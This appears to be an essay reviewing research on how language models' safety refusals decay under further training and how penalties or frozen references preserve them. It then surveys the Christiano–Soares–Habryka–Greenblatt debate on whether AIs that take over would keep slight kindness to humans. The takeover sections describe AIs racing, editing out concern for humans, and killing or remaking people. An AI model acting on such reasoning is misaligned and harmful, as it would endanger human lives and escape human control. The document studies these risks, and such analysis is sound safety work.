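The Qwen base models are a better example of weak tendencies, since they had not gone through safety training. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that models at this stage already contain weak circuits (small groups of internal components) that make them refuse some harmful requests. The base models' safety scores fell by at most 12 points, a smaller drop than in the refusal rates of Liu and colleagues' models. The tests and training methods differ too much for a firm comparison, but these results show no sign that weaker tendencies fade faster.

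Part of the measured decline may also reflect a gain in competence, because a muddled answer to a harmful request can count as safe. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memories had made an agent unsafe and found that some memories had mainly fixed the format of its output, so that it completed harmful tasks it had previously bungled. Such cases made up 0% to 39% of those examined, depending on the model and the test. The malware results don't have this problem, because they count only clear refusals.

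### What kept refusals in place

Liu and colleagues also found a way to prevent most of the loss. They used 1,429 harmful prompts to find the internal features that contributed most to refusing, which came to less than 2% of the total. Switching these off in a Llama model cut its refusals from 96% to 49%, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. They then trained the models to maximise

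task score − λ × (change in the safety features),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Refusals stayed above 95%, and the models improved at reasoning about as much as they had without the penalty. In a longer test on a larger model, the protection lasted for up to 5,000 steps. Rewarding safe answers directly worked less well and slowed the improvement in reasoning. The penalty also has a cost, since the models refused some harmless requests, though fewer than 18%. The paper gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, so it is unclear how strong the penalty had to be.

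Self-training can even make a model safer. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026) describes models that learned from their own answers while a frozen copy, given extra safety guidance, supervised every word. This improved safety and damaged reasoning less than training on fixed examples did. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) did not test safety, but it reports that models forgot less of their general ability when they trained on their own current output than when they imitated fixed answers.

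Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that reinforcement learning on given maths and coding problems preserved or improved safety. They credit a penalty for moving away from the starting model, together with rewards that have nothing to do with safety. In their theory, training makes each way of responding more likely in proportion to

exp(success rate / β),

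where β is the strength of the penalty. If safe and unsafe ways of responding succeed equally often, their proportions stay the same. But suppose that 90% of responses are safe and that training doubles the relative weight of the unsafe ones because they succeed more often. The safe share then falls to 90/110, or 82%. The theory also treats each prompt separately. In a real network, practice on coding problems changes parameters that affect the response to harmful requests, which may be how safety declined in the other experiments.

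In all the experiments that preserved safety, training used the original safety features, a frozen copy or the starting model as a fixed reference. Liu and colleagues' method also requires researchers to know what they want to protect, so they could not protect a slight liking for herons without first finding prompts that brought it out. The method might fail if refusal moved to other parts of the network, and *SafeEvo* reports that refusal circuits do change during safety training.

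### Habits and drives

A man who moves to a city where nobody queues may stop queuing within a year without deciding to. He still gets hungry every day, because his body restores hunger whatever else he learns. A model's tendency to refuse some requests seems more like queuing than hunger. Coding practice gives the model no occasion to refuse. Disuse alone wouldn't weaken this tendency, since a network's parameters stay the same until something changes them, but the practice also strengthens the opposite habit of doing whatever the task requires.

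Liu and colleagues' penalty maintains refusal roughly as the body maintains hunger, but someone has to include it in every round of training. An agent that understood its own training could include such a penalty itself, so the ability to reflect might protect a value from drift. However, the agent would give up very little performance to protect a value with a tiny weight.

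## The dispute over whether slight kindness to humans would survive reflection

In 2023, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued online about one possible weak value, a powerful AI's concern for human beings. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI, thought an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. But he read Soares and Yudkowsky as being about 90% sure that such an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on what humans want, and he saw no basis for that much confidence.

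### Evidence from one kind species

By "kindness", Christiano meant caring at least a little whether weak beings that already exist get what they want, measured by the share of its resources an agent would spend on this. He estimated that humanity would spend well over a millionth. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so even a trillionth of it is $100. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano noted that people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they don't believe in. By his estimate, humans, the only species of their kind anyone has observed, are at least a million times kinder than he took Soares and Yudkowsky to expect an AI to be.

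He also argued that a messy mind has many chances to include some kindness. Suppose an AI has 1,000 independent preferences, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is

1 − 0.999^1000,

or 63%. If each preference has a one-in-100 chance, a kind one is almost certain, but at one in a million the chance is only 0.1%. Nobody knows which figure is closest to the truth, and preferences that come from the same training may not be independent. In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that AIs won't pick up slight preferences from whatever concepts they encounter. They suspect that this is a human quirk, perhaps a product of peer pressure and a tribal past.

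Christiano thought that once a mind had a little kindness, selection would hardly affect that kindness, because a mind gives up almost nothing by devoting a trillionth of its resources to others.

One might object that humans single out kindness because they happen to have it, and then treat this accident of their own history as typical. Christiano accepts this objection for something like art, which people would ask about only because they happen to like it. But any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will be kind, even if the species isn't kind itself.

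Yudkowsky traced human kindness to about ten contingent factors, including the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano replied that a long list makes humans look less exceptional. If a species' kindness is the sum of ten independent influences of similar size, the relative variation between species is only about a third of what a single influence would produce, because high and low values partly cancel. AIs also have their own influences, such as training to imitate people and rewards for seeming kind.

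Humanity's treatment of cows limits what this evidence can show. People spend far more on raising animals for food than on giving animals what they want, so they could devote more than a millionth of their resources to kindness toward animals and still slaughter them in huge numbers. Christiano had set such cases aside because he was asking whether an AI would kill humans for a trivial gain, and he allowed that it might have stronger reasons to kill them.

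### Training that continues as the AI gets smarter

Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while people's ancestors were less intelligent, and if selection had stayed as strong once people were clever, they might eventually have become less kind. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so training could remove the sort of kindness that evolution left in humans.

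He thought this mattered only if kindness was a handicap in training. An AI that spent long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability would stop being kind, but many developers reward at least the appearance of kindness. The argument still convinced one reader that kind aliens were more likely, though the reader continued to doubt that AIs would be kind.

Christiano's condition may be too lenient. Shao and colleagues found that refusals dropped after coding practice, which suggests that a tendency can fade even when training never penalises it directly. Rewarding apparent kindness may also produce an AI that only appears kind.

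### Soares's reply

Soares denied that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship, he would choose that instead. An agent can therefore care a little about existing creatures and still do nothing to satisfy their preferences, if it can use the same resources for a related outcome it prefers.

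He also argued that an agent can care about weak beings in many ways, most of which would not preserve humanity. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives examples. An AI might grant any wish within a small energy budget, including a wish for the end of humanity. It might count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous. Or it might move human minds into a simulation, where the first person to master the controls would become a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to end up with a distorted version of human values rather than the real ones at a low weight.

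Christiano replied that most people who wanted to help some creatures would try something else if they found that the creatures hated the proposed help. Soares was more worried about help that its recipients would accept. People's preferences aren't very consistent, so they might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compared this to giving teenagers the power to commit permanently to their current philosophy. Christiano answered that trying to respect someone's preferences often includes respecting their autonomy, and that an AI would not need a perfect theory of what humans want to avoid killing them all.

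Christiano has the stronger argument about survival, because nearly everyone would tell an AI that they don't want to die, and an AI unsure how to help could leave people alone. His reply to the fish example is weaker, because an AI might know exactly what humans want and still prefer to make improved humans.

Soares wrote that the exchange had pushed him somewhat towards expecting a random unfriendly AI to keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them. He thought preferences about existing agents might be a common result of haphazard drives, and that this was enough to give the outcome a probability of at least one in 1,000. He wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude.

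In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he counted replacing people with an optimised imitation as killing them. The post claims that making an AI that still cares a tiny bit after reflection, at the limit of its abilities, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. In 2025, Soares still expected an AI's other preferences to distort any weak preference about humans. Much of his disagreement with Christiano is therefore about whether an AI would reinterpret its slight kindness to humans, rather than whether it would lose that kindness.

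### Would kindness come apart under reflection?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, gave Christiano a different reason for doubt. He thought it plausible but unlikely that an AI at about the human level would share the human idea of kindness. Even if it did, he expected that the idea would not survive as the AI gained power and revised its concepts, because kindness in Christiano's sense depends on notions such as "existing", "weak" and "preference", which may turn out to be confused. Habryka thought that after enough reflection he himself might not favour beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others who could exist instead.

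He compared this to religion. A person from a pre-modern society might be shocked that future people would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people don't feel they have betrayed a value, because they no longer believe such beings exist. An AI might come to regard its early concern for humans the same way.

Christiano pointed out that if careful thought dissolves kindness to existing beings, people who thought for long enough would also replace one another with something better. He doubted that humans would eliminate 99% of their kindness this way. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, also found this implausible. He could imagine giving up his own existence to free resources for something better, but only because he would already endorse that choice. He expected most people to spare others who wanted to live.

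Habryka largely accepted that his argument applied to humans. He expected kindness to diverge in thousands or perhaps millions of ways, so that even two people might reach conclusions that horrified each other.

Another participant objected that an AI that started with any kindness would steer its own development towards something still recognisably kind. Habryka replied that the AI might not notice anything going wrong, and that it would endorse where it ended up while humans would be appalled.

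Nobody can check Habryka's prediction, because no human has reflected for long enough or with enough power. This weakens Christiano's evidence, since the people whose kindness he cites have barely begun this kind of reflection. But it also makes it hard to be confident that their kindness would disappear. If reflection is as chaotic as Habryka thinks, some of its many possible outcomes presumably leave existing people alive.

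### What self-modification adds

Soares's and Habryka's arguments don't require an AI that can edit itself. An AI with fixed parameters could still remake humans to suit its other preferences, and it could change its mind about what kindness requires just by thinking, as people stopped believing in sky gods without altering their brains. In a footnote to the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they mostly wouldn't expect a preference for free people getting what they want to survive "once the AI started reflecting and self-modifying", but they give no separate reason why self-modification would matter. In Soares's and Habryka's arguments, self-modification would mainly let the AI reach its conclusion sooner and make that conclusion harder to reverse.

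A man who accepts an argument that animal suffering doesn't matter will probably still wince when a dog yelps, and the wince may send him back to look for a mistake in the argument. An AI, unlike a human, could delete the reaction and lose that prompt. The power to delete rival values also weakens the bargaining position of a mind's kind subagents. Christiano allowed that kindness could be measured by the share of subagents that were kind before bargaining, but that may be far more than the share they would get from the bargain.

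Self-modification could also protect kindness, because an AI could lock in its present idea of kindness before reflecting further. But doing so might prevent other improvements, and an AI that cared only very slightly would not give up much to do it.

### How little humans would cost

Christiano's argument depends on an AI needing very few resources to spare humans. Yudkowsky agrees that it would need few but denies that this alone would save anyone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give strangers $77 just because he can afford it.

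Yudkowsky aimed the Arnault analogy at people who think the solar system is so large that an AI would leave Earth alone without caring about it. He adds that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. An AI that wanted humans to live wouldn't need a large solar system, because 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly two quadrillionths of the Sun's output, although growing food would take more. The analogy therefore defeats the argument from size but not Christiano's argument. An AI that set aside a millionth of the Sun's output for humans would be setting aside about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

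Sparing humans would mainly delay an AI that planned to expand to other galaxies. In Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover, Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that keeping people alive would probably delay this expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving Earth's environment would probably use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Moving people into shelters would use less, and keeping only digital copies of them might use about a trillionth. Christiano made a similar estimate in 2023, between a billionth and a trillionth.

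### Does a slight concern buy a slight share?

One reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that an AI with a slight concern for humans need not spend even a billionth of its resources on them. If sparing Earth means giving up a galaxy, the AI loses 100 billion stars, however many galaxies remain. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends his whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples, much as the woman gave all her hours to work when each hour was worth as much as the one before.

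Greenblatt answered that he was describing a different kind of caring. A small motivation, as he used the term, meant a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much that came to, whereas he would call the shopper's attitude to apples a slight preference. He thought that humans often have the stronger kind of motivation, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

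The reader agreed that this describes people and coalitions of subagents, but doubted that it fits an AI trained by reinforcement learning. Greenblatt's definition resolves the arithmetic, but not the question of how likely an AI is to have that kind of motivation. Greenblatt himself noted that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no special reason to keep the humans who were already using some of it.

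The reader also pointed out that a long plan gives an AI many chances to abandon a slight preference. If sparing Earth takes 100 separate decisions and the AI favours Earth 99% of the time, the probability that it favours Earth in all 100 is only 37%.

If tiny preferences can decide what happens to Earth, an AI might also act on a tiny preference for making it more beautiful or more productive, with no place for people. Greenblatt counts such preferences as a separate risk, but notes that an AI could keep humans alive using few resources while remaking their planet. Someone asked Christiano why an AI with a trace of kindness would not also have a trace of cruelty. He thought training gave an AI much less reason to develop spite than evolution had given humans.

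### Competition between AIs

An AI might keep its kindness through reflection and still lose it to competition. One participant in a later discussion of the exchange predicted that AIs would spend most of their resources competing with one another and would edit out anything wasteful, including any concern for humans. Another described a form of natural selection in which AIs that build new AIs differ in how much they care about people, and those best at seizing resources multiply. Very small amounts of caring would be especially likely to disappear. Selection could have this effect even if no AI edited itself, because the kinder ones would leave fewer successors.

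This kind of selection is weak when kindness slows growth very little. If kindness slowed growth by a billionth a year instead of 1%, the kinder AIs would fall behind by only about one part in a million over 1,000 years.

But an AI can lose much more by helping humans if it is in a race. Suppose that two equally matched AIs double their industry every week, and one stops for a month to move people into shelters. By the time it starts again, its rival is nearly 20 times as large. Christiano argued in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* that moving a few days faster gains the AIs almost nothing as a group but can win one of them a much larger share. He thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

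A patient AI could avoid this handicap by acting as ruthlessly as its rivals until the race was over. Its kindness might survive, but the people probably would not, unless the AI had stored copies of their minds and counted reviving them as kindness. The AIs could save both the kindness and the people by making an agreement, if they learned how early enough. Self-modification might help, since AIs that could merge their goals would have less reason to race.

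### Estimates, and statements from 2026

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates a roughly 85% chance that AIs which take over will have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. He gives a roughly 20% chance that a small motivation won't be enough, for example because the AIs are racing or impatient, or because they never get round to acting on it. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough.

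Greenblatt attributes about 60% of his case to trade rather than kindness, for instance trade with aliens who might pay for humans to be kept alive. He puts the chance of enough intrinsic kindness at a little over 50%. If kindness were the only reason to spare humans, with the same 20% failure rate, the 70% estimate would fall to a little over 40%. A reader who accepted the outline of the argument gave only a 1% chance that training would produce the necessary preference. Such a large disagreement suggests that neither figure is supported by much evidence.

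Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs take over, and expects about half of all people to die on average. Of the extinction risk, 15 percentage points come from industrial expansion, four from AIs actively wanting to kill or transform people, and five from the takeover itself. A tiny motivation to spare humans would mainly reduce the risk from industrial expansion, because an AI that needed to kill people to take over, or that wanted to remake them, would have a stronger motive not to spare them.

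Yudkowsky and Soares expect a worse outcome. In Byrnes's summary of their view, in *sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, AI development is on a direct path to a superintelligence that is "not even slightly nice", unless there is a technical breakthrough.

Christiano had become more worried about takeover by 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. In November he said the risk of takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That month he also told an audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of the people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

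He does not withdraw his argument about kindness in these statements. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that many people would be reasonably likely to die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if humans could not keep their environment habitable. In 2023 he had already named three reasons for AIs to kill humanity that he considered likelier than complete indifference: conflict between powerful AIs, killing by weaker AIs during a takeover, and preferences that conflict with human survival, such as a wish to turn Earth into a giant data centre. Slight concern for humans might not prevent deaths from any of these.
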